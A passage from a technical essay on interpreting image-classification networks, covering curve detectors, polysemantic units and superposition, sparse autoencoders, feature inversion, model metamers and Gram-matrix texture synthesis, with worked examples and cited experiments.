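The trend is easy to see, and readers can check that the examples aren't outliers because the appendix shows every channel in these modules. But the evidence consists of people's descriptions of the images, with four labelled examples representing the 512 channels in module 4c. Nobody measured how complex a unit's preferred pattern is or tested whether a second person would choose the same words.

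The modules also overlap more than the five words suggest. Texture detectors persist as far as 4e, including some for ice cream, bread and cauliflower. According to the appendix, the units of 5b, the last module before the classifier, no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas, so the sequence doesn't end in clean objects either. The five words describe the most elaborate patterns found at each depth better than they describe a typical unit.

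Some labels are a matter of judgement even after close study. One unit in module 4a looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with some odd secondary responses. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found from photographs that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The unit could therefore be labelled as detecting a shape or an object, and they use it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

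Zhu and Cangelosi report a similar progression in MobileNet, a small network designed years later. Its early layers produced edge-like stripes, its middle layers honeycombs and spirals, and its later layers fur, eyes and flower-like forms. They also judged the images by eye and used the same priors, a Fourier basis and random transformations, so any distortion from these would appear in both studies.

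The weights provide better evidence that later units are composed of earlier ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in module 4c that responds to cars. Its weights from the preceding layer are positive for window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and for wheel detectors in the lower part. Receptive field size alone can't explain that arrangement, because the network had to learn it in training.

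### Dumbbells with arms

Google's optimized images of dumbbells also showed muscular arms, the best-known case of an optimized image showing something its makers hadn't expected. The prior that neighbouring pixels should be correlated favours smooth regions but contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network. Arm-like shapes raised the "dumbbell" score, at least under the conditions of the search.

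Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had failed to capture the essence of a dumbbell, and suggested that it may never have received a photograph of one without an arm. The picture doesn't fully support either claim. Maximization pushes the score far beyond the values that photographs produce, and arms could raise an already very high score even if the network recognizes a dumbbell on the floor perfectly well. The post reports no test of this, though one would be simple to run.

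Take photographs of people lifting dumbbells and make four versions of each: the original, one with the arm painted out, one with the dumbbell painted out, and one with both painted out. Let S(dumbbell, arm) be the average "dumbbell" score, with 1 for present and 0 for painted out. Then

- S(1,1) − S(1,0) measures how much the arm helps when there is a dumbbell;
- S(0,1) − S(0,0) measures how much an arm counts as evidence on its own.

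Painting out any part of an image disturbs it, so one should also cover patches of the same size elsewhere as a comparison. If the first difference is large and many dumbbells lose their correct label without the arm, the network uses arms to classify dumbbells. If the difference is close to zero, the association exists but probably matters little for ordinary photographs.

Counting the arms in the training photographs would show whether the explanation is plausible. Testing the cause would require adding photographs of dumbbells on racks and floors, retraining the network, and repeating the four-way comparison. Until then, the picture is a good reason to suspect that the network learned to associate arms with dumbbells, and without it probably no one would have thought to check.

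### Curve detectors, a picture that researchers checked

The most thorough check of this kind covers ten units in module 3b whose optimized images show curves. Each responds to arcs in one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. The units are in the module's 5 × 5 filter branch, where the calculated receptive field is 91 pixels wide, enough to hold roughly a quarter of such a circle. Cammarata and colleagues aimed to show that these units respond to curves themselves, rather than to something that accompanies curves, and that they have no important second function.

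"Curve Detectors" first examined responses to natural images, mostly for unit 379, which responds to only 11% of the image patches in the dataset. Among patches sampled across the whole range of activations, the strongest responses consistently came from curves like the one in the optimized image. Curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle produced weaker responses, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away produced the most negative values before rectification.

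Cammarata then sorted over 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations. Activations differed clearly between his categories, but he had noticed no curve in many of the patches that activated the unit. When the team traced the activation back through the weights to the preceding layer, they found subtle curves in many of these patches and suggested that the unit detects curves better than a person does. They may be right, but this second inspection is weaker evidence than the blind sorting, because they knew the unit had responded and the traced pictures come from feature visualization.

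Clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activity when each patch is weighted by its activation. Weighting is needed because strong responses are so rare that they disappear among weak ones in a plain count of patches. The team attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, an explanation they only partly tested.

Tuning curves provided a further check. As *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains, this standard method in neuroscience shows how a unit's response changes as a single property of the image varies. When the team rotated photographs that excited one curve unit, its response faded and the unit for the neighbouring orientation responded instead. Drawn curves, whose radius and angle the experimenters could set exactly, raised the units' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average. The units responded much the same whatever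 the colour or brightness, but less to sharp angles than to smooth arcs.

The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift a response by several standard deviations. The optimized images did not reveal this weakness because random rotations during optimization would average such effects out.

Reading the weights requires no pictures of curves. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of the simpler curve detectors in module 3a to each unit in 3b. (Strictly, this grid is the product of two sets of weights, ignoring a rectification between them.) When two units have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit responds when short arcs line up into a longer one. When the orientations are opposite, the weights are negative. In a sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and others used this principle to set the weights of a small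 network by hand. Its units responded to drawn curves of various radii and angles approximately as the learned units do.

The optimized images were therefore accurate for these units. The checks have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all point to curves by accident. Olah and colleagues still allow for some rare second stimulus and for many small weights they don't understand. The team expected to spend a week on the family but needed months, so nobody is going to do the same for every channel in the network. Curves are also an easy case, since one can draw them with a known radius and angle, which is harder with dog snouts.

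### Units with several meanings

Channel 55 of module 4e is harder to label because it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* describes it as responding to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Three years later, Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argue that it isn't detecting a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts appear separately in the optimized images.

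A single optimized image of a polysemantic unit can mislead. It may show only one of the patterns the unit responds to, because gradient ascent strengthens whichever pattern happens to be strongest in the starting noise. Or it may merge several patterns into a collage that resembles nothing in the dataset, which could be part of the problem in module 5b.

One remedy is to make several images at once and penalize them for resembling each other. *Feature Visualization* measures resemblance with a Gram matrix G, the table of inner products between all pairs of channels in a layer, summed over positions. It adds to the objective the term

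−Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of images a and b,

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers. For channel 143 of module 4a, the ordinary image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and what they shared was fur. Photographs agreed, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The method has its own side effects, though. The pressure to differ can insert unrelated details (eyes, again), and it won't necessarily separate the meanings where a person would.

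Even perfect optimized images for every unit in a layer could miss something the layer represents. Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads information from the car detector in 4c over several units in the next layer that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets a layer represent more features than it has units.

A made-up example shows how it can work. Suppose a layer has 100 units, each with an activation of 1 for its own dog feature, and a car adds 0.1 to all of them. A later unit adds up the 100 activations, each with a weight of 0.1:

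| Image contains | Activations | Sum in the later unit |
|---|---|---|
| a car | 100 units at 0.1 | 1.0 |
| one dog feature | 1 unit at 1 | 0.1 |
| ten dog features | 10 units at 1 | 1.0 |

The later unit can detect cars reliably as long as few dog features occur together. But each of the 100 units is ten times as sensitive to its dog feature as to cars, so maximizing each unit separately might well produce 100 pictures of dogs. The layer encodes cars in a direction, or weighted combination of units, which images optimized for individual units would not reveal.

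### Searching for directions instead of units

If information can lie in directions, one needs a way to choose which ones to visualize. Szegedy and others reported in 2013 that random directions looked as meaningful as single units. Later researchers found single units interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* partly agrees with both, reporting that random directions often make sense, but less often than units do. These comparisons don't identify the directions the network relies on.

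A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns directions from the activations. It approximates the list of activations a at one position of a layer as

a ≈ b + Σᵢ hᵢ dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and hᵢ ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i at that position. Training makes the error small while also penalizing the total strength, λ Σᵢ hᵢ‖dᵢ‖. The autoencoder has more features than the layer has units, but because of the penalty only a few are active for any given input. If the layer really does pack many rarely co-occurring features into few units, this is a sensible way to recover them.

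Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to five early layers of the network, with two to eight times as many features as units and 5 billion training activations. The curve detectors were a good test because the ten units leave gaps in the range of orientations. Gorton found features that respond to curves at some of the missing angles. She confirmed this with drawn curves like those in the earlier study, so the result doesn't depend on interpreting optimized images.

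She also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the method had failed, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger, which supports her suspicion. This result also means that the list of features depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

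Gorton calls the paper a very early report and says that she presents examples without systematically defending a general claim. For most features the evidence is still an optimized image and a set of photographs, though she sampled the photographs from ten levels of activation so as not to judge a feature only by those that activated it most. She also found that Lucent, a software library for making optimized images, had introduced small errors when converting Inception-V1 to another framework, which significantly changed the network's behaviour.

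Another approach, *PURE* (2024), splits a polysemantic unit into separate features, one for each circuit of earlier units that drives its responses. *PURE* reports cleaner separation than with methods that use only the activations.

Autoencoder features can also be used to test what a network uses. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer before the classifier in a ResNet-18 adapted to ten ImageNet classes. He used activation maximization to confirm that one feature responded to the dimpled texture of golf balls. To suppress a feature, he shrank each final-layer weight in proportion to the feature's contribution to the activation which that weight multiplies. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero but barely affected the other classes.

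A feature for towers responded both to churches and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognizing petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, presumably because the network has other cues for them, such as steeples and stained glass. This test shows how much each class depends on the association, which is the evidence missing for the dumbbells. The setting was much easier, however, with ten dissimilar classes and a layer whose output goes straight to the classifier. In a middle layer, the same edit would pass through many more layers before reaching a class score.

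## Rebuilding a picture from one layer

An optimized image shows what activates a unit, but not how much of an ordinary photograph a layer retains. Feature inversion tests this by rebuilding the photograph from the layer's activations alone.

### The content loss

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, arrange a layer's activations in a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position. For conv4_1 of VGG-19 and a standard input, the matrix has 512 rows and 28 × 28 = 784 columns. Let P be the matrix for the photograph and F the matrix for the image under construction. The content loss is half the squared difference between them:

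L = ½ Σᵢⱼ (Fᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)², summed over all channels i and positions j.

The program computes P once and then starts from white noise, so anything recognizable in the result must come from the activations. The derivative of L with respect to Fᵢⱼ is Fᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ if Fᵢⱼ is positive and zero if the rectifier has set Fᵢⱼ to zero. The program backpropagates these derivatives to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, then adjusts the pixels in the opposite direction.

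In DeepDream, the push on a unit equals the unit's own activation, so the activation keeps growing. In reconstruction, the push equals P − F, the photograph's activation minus the current image's. If the photograph produced an activation of 5 and the current image produces 2, the push is 3. The push falls to zero when the activation reaches 5 and turns negative above that. An inactive unit gets no push even if its target is 5, and can become active only as a side effect when the program changes the image to adjust other units.

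The linear layer a = Wx, used earlier to explain DeepDream, gives an idea of what such a search can recover. The gradient is WᵀW(x − x₀), where x₀ is the photograph, so each step multiplies the remaining error in pattern vᵢ by 1 − ησᵢ². Adding a penalty of ½λ‖x‖², a crude prior that favours plain grey, changes where the search ends. It then recovers only a fraction σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) of the pattern's original strength. With η and λ both at 0.1:

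| Layer's response to the pattern (σ²) | Error left after 10 steps | Error left after 1,000 steps | Strength recovered with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6% | 0% | 98% |
| 1 | 35% | 0% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 37% | 9% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If the layer discards a pattern completely (σ² = 0), the starting noise stays in the picture, or the prior replaces it with grey. The layer does encode the pattern in the third row, but so faintly that after a short search or with a prior, it looks almost as if the layer had discarded it. Errors in this pattern are hard to detect from the loss, because they add only a hundredth as much to it as equal errors in a pattern with σ² = 1.

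### What survives at each depth

Gatys and his colleagues rebuilt a photograph from five layers of VGG-19. The reconstructions from conv1_1, conv2_1 and conv3_1 were almost perfect. Those from conv4_1 and conv5_1 kept the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixel values. The conference version, *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016), uses the second layer of each block instead and reports the same result. It also notes that the method has no image prior.

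The output of conv4_1 contains more numbers than the image, so the layer's size can't explain the missing detail. Either training led the network to discard the detail or encode it faintly, or the search ended too early. Gatys and his co-authors judged the pictures by eye and don't report how closely the final activations matched those of the original image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi did measure the match. They used a close copy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones called fc6, fc7 and fc8. The last of these produces the class scores. For 100 photographs that the network had not trained on, they inverted every stage and divided the remaining distance between the activations by the average distance between two different photographs. An error of 100% therefore means that the match is no better than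 with an unrelated photograph. They repeated the experiment with three strengths of a smoothness prior, each ten times the one before:

| Layer | Weak prior | Medium prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| fc7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

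The errors in the table compare activations, not pixels, so the low error at fc8 does not show that this layer preserves the photograph best. Its activations are easy to match because its 1,000 scores constrain the image so little. To a first approximation, there are more than 150,000 independent ways to change the image slightly without altering any of the scores. At conv1, by contrast, the strong prior quadruples the error because it smooths away detail that the layer encodes.

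The images reconstructed from the convolutional layers were all photographically faithful, though they grew fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers were collages of parts that resembled parts of the original. For example, when a photograph of a flamingo was reconstructed from the last layers, the result showed several flamingos or pieces of flamingo in different places and sizes.

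Mahendran and Vedaldi made these deep reconstructions with the strong prior, which they chose partly because the results were easier to interpret. When they used a much weaker prior, the activations matched even better, but the images barely resembled anything natural. An image can therefore match the fc8 activations without being legible, and much of the legibility of these reconstructions comes from the prior.

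The same procedure can compare parts of a layer. AlexNet's early layers contain two groups of channels that process the image separately. Reconstructions from one group consisted mainly of coarse patches of colour, and those from the other of fine differences in brightness, although nobody had designed the filters to specialise in this way.

### A decoder that learns to reconstruct

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate reconstruction network, or decoder, f for each layer of a near-copy of AlexNet. Using ImageNet photographs, they minimized the average of

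‖x − f(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the layer's activations and x for the photograph that produced them. This loss compares pixels, whereas the content loss compares activations. The best possible output is the average of all the natural images that could have produced φ, weighted by how common they are. Where these images agree, the reconstruction is sharp, and where they differ, it is blurred.

The decoders preserved far more of the original image's appearance at the deep layers than Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimization did. The decoders' pixel error roughly doubled between conv5 and fc6, but colours and rough positions survived as far as fc8. The optimized reconstructions from these layers were sharper but had the wrong colours and positions.

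To test whether the blur was due to the sizes of the layers, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the decoders again while also letting AlexNet's own weights change, which turned the pair into an autoencoder. The images now came back almost perfectly from conv5 and much more sharply from the fully connected layers. Layers of the same size can therefore hold much more of the picture, and the difference between the two sets of reconstructions gives an estimate of how much the network loses because it was trained only to classify.

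They also replaced all the non-zero activations in fc6 with a single value. The reconstruction hardly changed, so nearly all the information the decoder uses from this layer is in which units are active. The content loss, by contrast, penalizes any deviation from the exact activation values.

### Why the two methods disagree

Suppose a layer encodes that a picture contains a ball but not whether it is on the left or right. The ball has a brightness of 200 and the background 100, and we compare one pixel from each side. A search that matches the activations returns either (200, 100) or (100, 200). If the ball appears on each side equally often in the training photographs, the decoder returns (150, 150), which shows a faint ball on both sides.

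The decoder's squared pixel error is always 50² + 50² = 5,000. The search has no error half the time and an error of 100² + 100² = 20,000 the other half, for an average of 10,000. The decoder's average error is therefore half as large, although neither method had any information about the ball's position.

If the ball is on the left in 90% of the training photographs, the decoder returns (190, 110), and the position appears to have survived in the layer when it actually comes from the training set. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw a similar effect when they trained decoders on older, hand-designed image features computed from black-and-white versions of photographs. The features contained no colour, but the decoders often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly. In other cases they left areas grey or chose the wrong colour.

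The colours recovered from AlexNet can't all be guesses of this kind. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green or blue, and recovered the new colour precisely from fc8. Blue apples are presumably rare in ImageNet, so the activations must have contained information about the colour.

If fc8 encodes colour, there are two possible reasons why a search that matches fc8 to within 8.5% gets it wrong. The first, suggested by the third row of the linear example, is that the colour signal may be faint. A decoder can learn to amplify a faint but reliable signal, but such a signal barely affects the content loss, and a strong prior overrides it. The second is that activations that reliably indicate blue in natural photographs may not do so in the stranger images that a search can reach. Either way, the missing colours in the optimized images are weak evidence that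 the layer had discarded colour.

A later method produces sharper pictures with a decoder. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the earlier blur to averaging over all possible reconstructions. As *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) summarizes it, the remedy is to also train the decoder against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real photographs. This discourages blur, because a blurred image is easy to recognize as artificial, but it can't restore information that the layer has lost. The blurred reconstructions are less attractive, but they make the uncertainty about that information visible.

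### Images that match for the network but not for people

A metamer is an image that differs physically from another but produces the same responses in a given system. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) used feature inversion to make neural network metamers of natural images, then asked people what they saw. People recognized the metamers matched at early layers but not those matched at deep layers.

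In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extended the experiment to many more networks. They deliberately left out image priors. To help silent units reach their targets, they let the gradient pass through the rectifiers of the matched layer. Each search ran for 24,000 steps. They kept an image only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of images.

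The study used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and knife. Each participant saw every photograph only once, either as the original or as a metamer from one stage of one network. The image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and the participant then chose among 16 icons. Guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

People identified roughly nine in ten of the natural photographs. In most networks they also recognized the early-stage metamers, which closely resembled the originals. The rate then declined with depth and approached the 6% level at the latest stages, where many of the images looked like noise. People's mistakes also followed no reliable pattern. Feather and colleagues found this decline in all five networks in their main comparison, including AlexNet and VGG-19. In VGG-19 they tested the end of each convolutional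 block and four later stages.

Imperfect matching doesn't seem to be the reason. The correlations between the two sets of activations were generally close to 1, and people recognized the less well-matched images about as often as the others.

Some changes to the networks helped, and others made surprisingly little difference:

- Networks trained on larger datasets showed the same decline. So did networks trained without labels, although some of these had more recognizable metamers at intermediate stages.
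- Training on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, brought no improvement.
- Adversarial training, in which the network must learn to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to mislead it, made deep metamers significantly more recognizable. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect.
- Blurring the feature maps before shrinking them helped a great deal at intermediate stages but little at the last ones.

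People still recognized metamers from the late stages of adversarially trained networks less often than natural photographs. A network's resistance to misleading changes also doesn't fully explain how recognizable its metamers are. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.099).

They also tried adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness prior to the search for AlexNet metamers. It improved recognition, though less than adversarial training did, and the metamers remained far less recognizable than photographs. The network's weights were the same with and without the prior, so the improvement directly measures how much a prior can make a layer's encoding look better than it is.

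Other networks also mostly failed to recognize the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. In general, metamers that were hard for people to recognize were also hard for other networks. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network, rather than something any system must ignore to recognize objects. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this view. Late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognizable there too, but images matched to several networks at once could look natural and recognizable.

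### In what sense deep layers hold content

Gatys and his co-authors call the activations of the higher layers the "content representation", since they capture the objects in a scene and how they are arranged. For the layer that style transfer normally uses, conv4_2, this seems reasonable. Their reconstructions from this part of the network showed the scene without the help of a prior. (Their readers had an easier task than Feather's participants, though, because they could compare each reconstruction with the original.)

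At the end of the network, "content" becomes ambiguous. Decoders can recover a good deal of the photograph from the activations there, but metamers show that an image in which people recognize nothing can produce nearly the same activations. These findings are compatible because a decoder has to distinguish only between natural photographs, whereas the search for a metamer covers all possible images. If a decoder were given the activations of a metamer that looks like noise, it should return a blurred version of the original photograph, including objects that nobody could find in the metamer, because its input would be almost the same.

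This rules out the claim that two images produce the same activations in a deep layer only if a person sees the same things in them. It could still be true that, among natural-looking images, similar activations go with similar content. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Participants compared photographs of scenes with generated versions, some of them based on where a viewer had looked. For the versions based on where a viewer had looked, people more often judged the two images to be the same when their activations were more similar in an AlexNet trained to cope with blur. This held for early, middle and late layers.

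Each person might have blind spots that no one else shares. Feather and colleagues can't test this, because nobody can run a gradient search through a human brain. They doubt that such blind spots are unavoidable, since changes in training and architecture reduced them in networks. They also warn that passing their test proves little, since a system that copied its input would pass perfectly without recognizing anything.

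Inversion measures what a layer discards, but only under a stated prior, such as a smoothness penalty, a decoder's training photographs or the noise at the start of the search. It doesn't measure how later steps use the information that survives. In the apple experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five largest activations in fc8 to zero, and the decoder still reconstructed the picture about as well, because most of the information it relied on was in the small scores of the other classes. Those scores had no effect on the label, which depends only on which score is the largest.

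## Texture statistics and what remains when position is discarded

Feature inversion gives every position in a layer its own target. The texture model of Gatys and colleagues needs a looser target, because two photographs of the same gravel look alike even though the stones lie in different places. Style transfer later adopted the model's formula as its style loss.

### The Gram matrix

In terms of the activation matrix F from the content loss, with one row per channel and one column per position, the entries of the Gram matrix G are

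Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ, summed over all positions k.

A diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is the total squared activation of channel i. An off-diagonal entry Gᵢⱼ is large when channels i and j are strongly active at the same positions. For a photograph of a lawn, the entry for a "green" channel and a "thin upright line" channel would be large. Shuffling the positions only changes the order in which the products are added, so G stays the same.

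A row of four positions and two channels is enough to show what this loses:

| Image | Channel A | Channel B | G_AA, G_BB | G_AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| two halves | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0 |

If one channel in a layer responds to dark and another to light, an image that alternates evenly between dark and light has the same Gram matrix at that layer as an image whose left half is dark and right half is light.

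The next layer's Gram matrix can differ between the stripes and the two halves. For example, a unit that computes max(0, A(p) + B(p+1) − 1) from two neighbouring positions responds where dark is followed by light. Its outputs are 1, 0, 1 for the stripes and 0, 1, 0 for the two halves, so its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix is 2 for the stripes and 1 for the halves.

A layer's Gram matrix can record arrangements that fit inside one receptive field, so a wider field lets it record larger ones. It still misses arrangements larger than the field, except where overlapping fields happen to constrain them. For example, the rows AABABB and ABAABB contain the same neighbouring pairs (one AA, two AB, one BA, one BB). Units that cover only two positions therefore give both rows the same Gram matrix, whatever their weights. Units that cover three positions can give them different ones, because BAB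 occurs only in the first row.

### The loss and its gradient

To make a new sample of a texture, the program starts from noise and searches for an image whose Gram matrices Ĝ match those of the source. Layer l contributes

Eₗ = 1/(4Nₗ²Mₗ²) · Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Ĝᵢⱼ)²,

where Nₗ is the number of channels and Mₗ the number of positions. Each entry of G is a sum over Mₗ positions and there are Nₗ² entries, so without the division, layers with large maps or many channels would dominate. The 4 cancels when one takes the derivative. The total loss is Σ wₗEₗ, with a weight wₗ of 1 for each layer in use and 0 for the others.

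For an active unit, channel i at position k, the push that lowers the loss is

1/(Nₗ²Mₗ²) · Σⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Ĝᵢⱼ) F̂ⱼₖ.

If green and upright lines occur together more often in the source than in the current image, the difference in brackets is positive. The update then strengthens upright lines where the image is already green, and green where it already has upright lines. No position has its own target, so the starting noise determines where each blade of grass appears.

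Before using the network, Gatys and colleagues rescaled its weights so that every channel has an average activation of 1 across many images. As in the DeepDream example, this rescaling doesn't change the network's output, but it does affect the loss. Without it, a channel with activations ten times as large would add 10,000 times as much to the loss through its diagonal entry. They also replaced max pooling with average pooling, which gave slightly cleaner pictures. The pictures therefore come from a slightly modified version of the network that was trained to classify.

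### Textures made from more and more layers

Matching only conv1_1 produces images with little structure, close to noise with the same spectrum as the source. As Gatys and colleagues added layers, the results matched the source at larger and larger scales. With all layers up to pool4, they judged the textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, and adding higher layers brought no further improvement.

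They also ran the procedure on an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The result kept small regions of the picture intact but scattered them. The intact regions grew as more layers were included in the match, as expected from the widening receptive fields.

However, the comparison is cumulative because the "pool4" textures also match every earlier layer. They show what pool4 adds to those layers but don't isolate its own contribution. In the 2015 experiments, texture synthesis failed with random weights and worked less well with a network similar to AlexNet. But *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports that a single layer of random filters can often rival the trained network.

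### Brick walls

The method fails on very regular, man-made structures. A synthesized brick wall may have convincing brick and mortar surfaces but rows that don't line up, because the alignment spans the whole picture and each receptive field covers only part of it.

Small receptive fields may not be the whole explanation. Liu and Gousseau (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Through Convolutional Neural Networks and Spectrum Constraints*, tried a network with 7 × 7 filters and also tried using more layers, and neither solved the problem. What did help in many cases was a term that looks at the image directly. Each of the waves that make up an image has a phase (where its crests lie) as well as an amplitude. A wall with a brick every 40 pixels has strong peaks in amplitude at the matching wavelengths. The added term is

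β · ½‖x − x̃‖²,

where x̃ is the image closest to x that has the same amplitudes as the source, and β sets the term's strength. For a greyscale image, one obtains x̃ by keeping the phases of x and replacing its amplitudes. This restored the layout of a checkerboard and two brick walls, and made a façade with windows more regular, though not fully convincing. It failed on a texture with a more complicated global structure.

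Other remedies record spacing inside the network. Berger and Memisevic proposed multiplying channel i at each position by channel j a fixed distance δ away. In the four-position example with δ = 1, the product of channel A with its shifted copy is 0 for the stripes and 1 for the two halves, so one layer is enough to separate them. In *Image Inpainting for High-Resolution Textures using CNN Texture Synthesis*, Laube, Grunwald and colleagues (2017) used such shifted tables and a smaller copy of the image to fill 512-pixel holes in textures 2,048 pixels wide.

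At high resolution, even irregular textures lose their large-scale organization when synthesized by matching Gram matrices. For textures 1,024 pixels wide, Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *High Resolution Neural Texture Synthesis with Long Range Constraints*, used a scheme much like DeepDream's octaves. The scheme first matches the Gram matrices of a reduced copy, then enlarges the result and uses it as the starting image for the next size. On a copy a quarter as wide, the same filters cover four times as much of the texture in each direction.

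Ninety-three volunteers, mostly doctoral students and researchers, gave 3,170 answers in a comparison of five methods on 20 textures. According to a model fitted to the answers, viewers would prefer the multi-scale version to the original method about 94% of the time for large-scale structure and 83% for detail. Adding the spectrum term improved the large-scale structure of regular textures but made the detail slightly worse.

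Gonthier and colleagues also dropped the Gram matrices and instead matched each channel's autocorrelation, which records how the channel's activations repeat across the map but not how different channels activate together. This gave the best results on some very structured textures and failed on others. Good textures therefore don't always require Gram matrices.

### A description or a copy

The number of statistics in the model raises a doubt. G is symmetric, so a layer with N channels supplies N(N + 1)/2 different entries, or 131,328 for the 512 channels of pool4. Gatys and colleagues tried four versions:

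| What the search matches | Statistics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices of all layers up to pool4 | 852,000 | almost indistinguishable from the source |
| Gram matrices of conv1_1 and pool1 to pool4 | 177,000 | hardly any loss |
| the same five layers, reduced to 64 combinations of channels each | 10,000 | little further loss |
| channel averages of the five layers | 1,024 | already "interesting textures" |

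A 224 × 224-pixel image has roughly 150,000 colour values. If the 852,000 statistics were independent and the search matched them exactly, there would be far more equations than unknown colour values, and the source image would probably be almost the only solution. The "texture model" would then, in effect, store the source image.

The statistics are far from independent, though. In a 224-pixel image, pool4 has 14 × 14 = 196 positions and 512 × 196 ≈ 100,000 activations, so the 131,328 distinct entries in its Gram matrix can't all vary freely. When a layer has fewer positions than channels (M < N), its Gram matrix has at most NM − M(M − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. The subtracted term counts the rotations that mix the M columns of F without changing G. This leaves about 81,000 degrees of freedom for pool4. The five layers of the 177,000 version have about 127,000, somewhat fewer than the number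 of values in the image.

The multi-scale experiments of Gonthier and colleagues offer a way to check this reasoning, because they used these same five layers and varied the size of the smallest copy. The third column of the table applies the formula to each size:

| Width of smallest copy | Colour values | Independent statistics, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (no reduction) | 3,146,000 | 177,000 | large structures lost |
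| 256 | 197,000 | 144,000 | best |
| 128 | 49,000 | 76,000 | very similar to the source |
| 64 | 12,000 | 35,000 | almost a copy |

Copying begins where the statistics start to outnumber the values. Gonthier and colleagues also suspected that the number of statistics causes copying, but it may not be the only cause. In an image 128 pixels wide, a pool4 receptive field of 124 pixels covers nearly the whole picture, so the Gram matrix can record arrangements of almost any size. Both explanations predict the same onset, and separating them would require a test with few statistics and a small image.

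At full size, the method doesn't copy the source in any obvious way. For each pixel of a synthesized texture, Gonthier and colleagues looked up the most similar small patch in the source. In a copied region, the displacement between each pixel and its match would be the same. Only the two older methods they included, which assemble textures from patches of the source, produced large regions like this. The test is rough, as they admit, and would miss a copy with slight distortions or noise.

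More recent work shows how few statistics can describe a texture. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, trained a pair of networks to remove noise from a million texture patches, each 128 pixels wide. The networks receive information about the clean patch only through a list of 512 numbers, and training also yields 512 statistics that can be matched in place of Gram matrices. Zhao and Simoncelli compared the results with those of the 177,000-statistic Gram model using DreamSim, an automatic score of how similar two images look to people. Of 599 test textures about as uniform as the training patches, the small model scored better on 411 and the Gram model on 118, with 70 ties. On 5,041 less uniform images, the two were about even, 1,987 to 1,994.

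Zhao and Simoncelli's network has an advantage on the uniform textures because it trained on that kind, whereas VGG-19 learned its channels for a different purpose. Even so, the result suggests that a good Gram texture shows only that the statistics are sufficient to reproduce the appearance, and most of them may be unnecessary.

### Comparing two distributions

Which statistics matter is easier to see after rewriting the loss, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, did. They treat each column of F as one sample, a list of N numbers that describes what the layer responds to at one position. An image then gives a cloud of M samples with no order. Let fₖ be the samples from the new image and sₖ those from the source. Multiplying out the sum of squared entries of Ĝ gives

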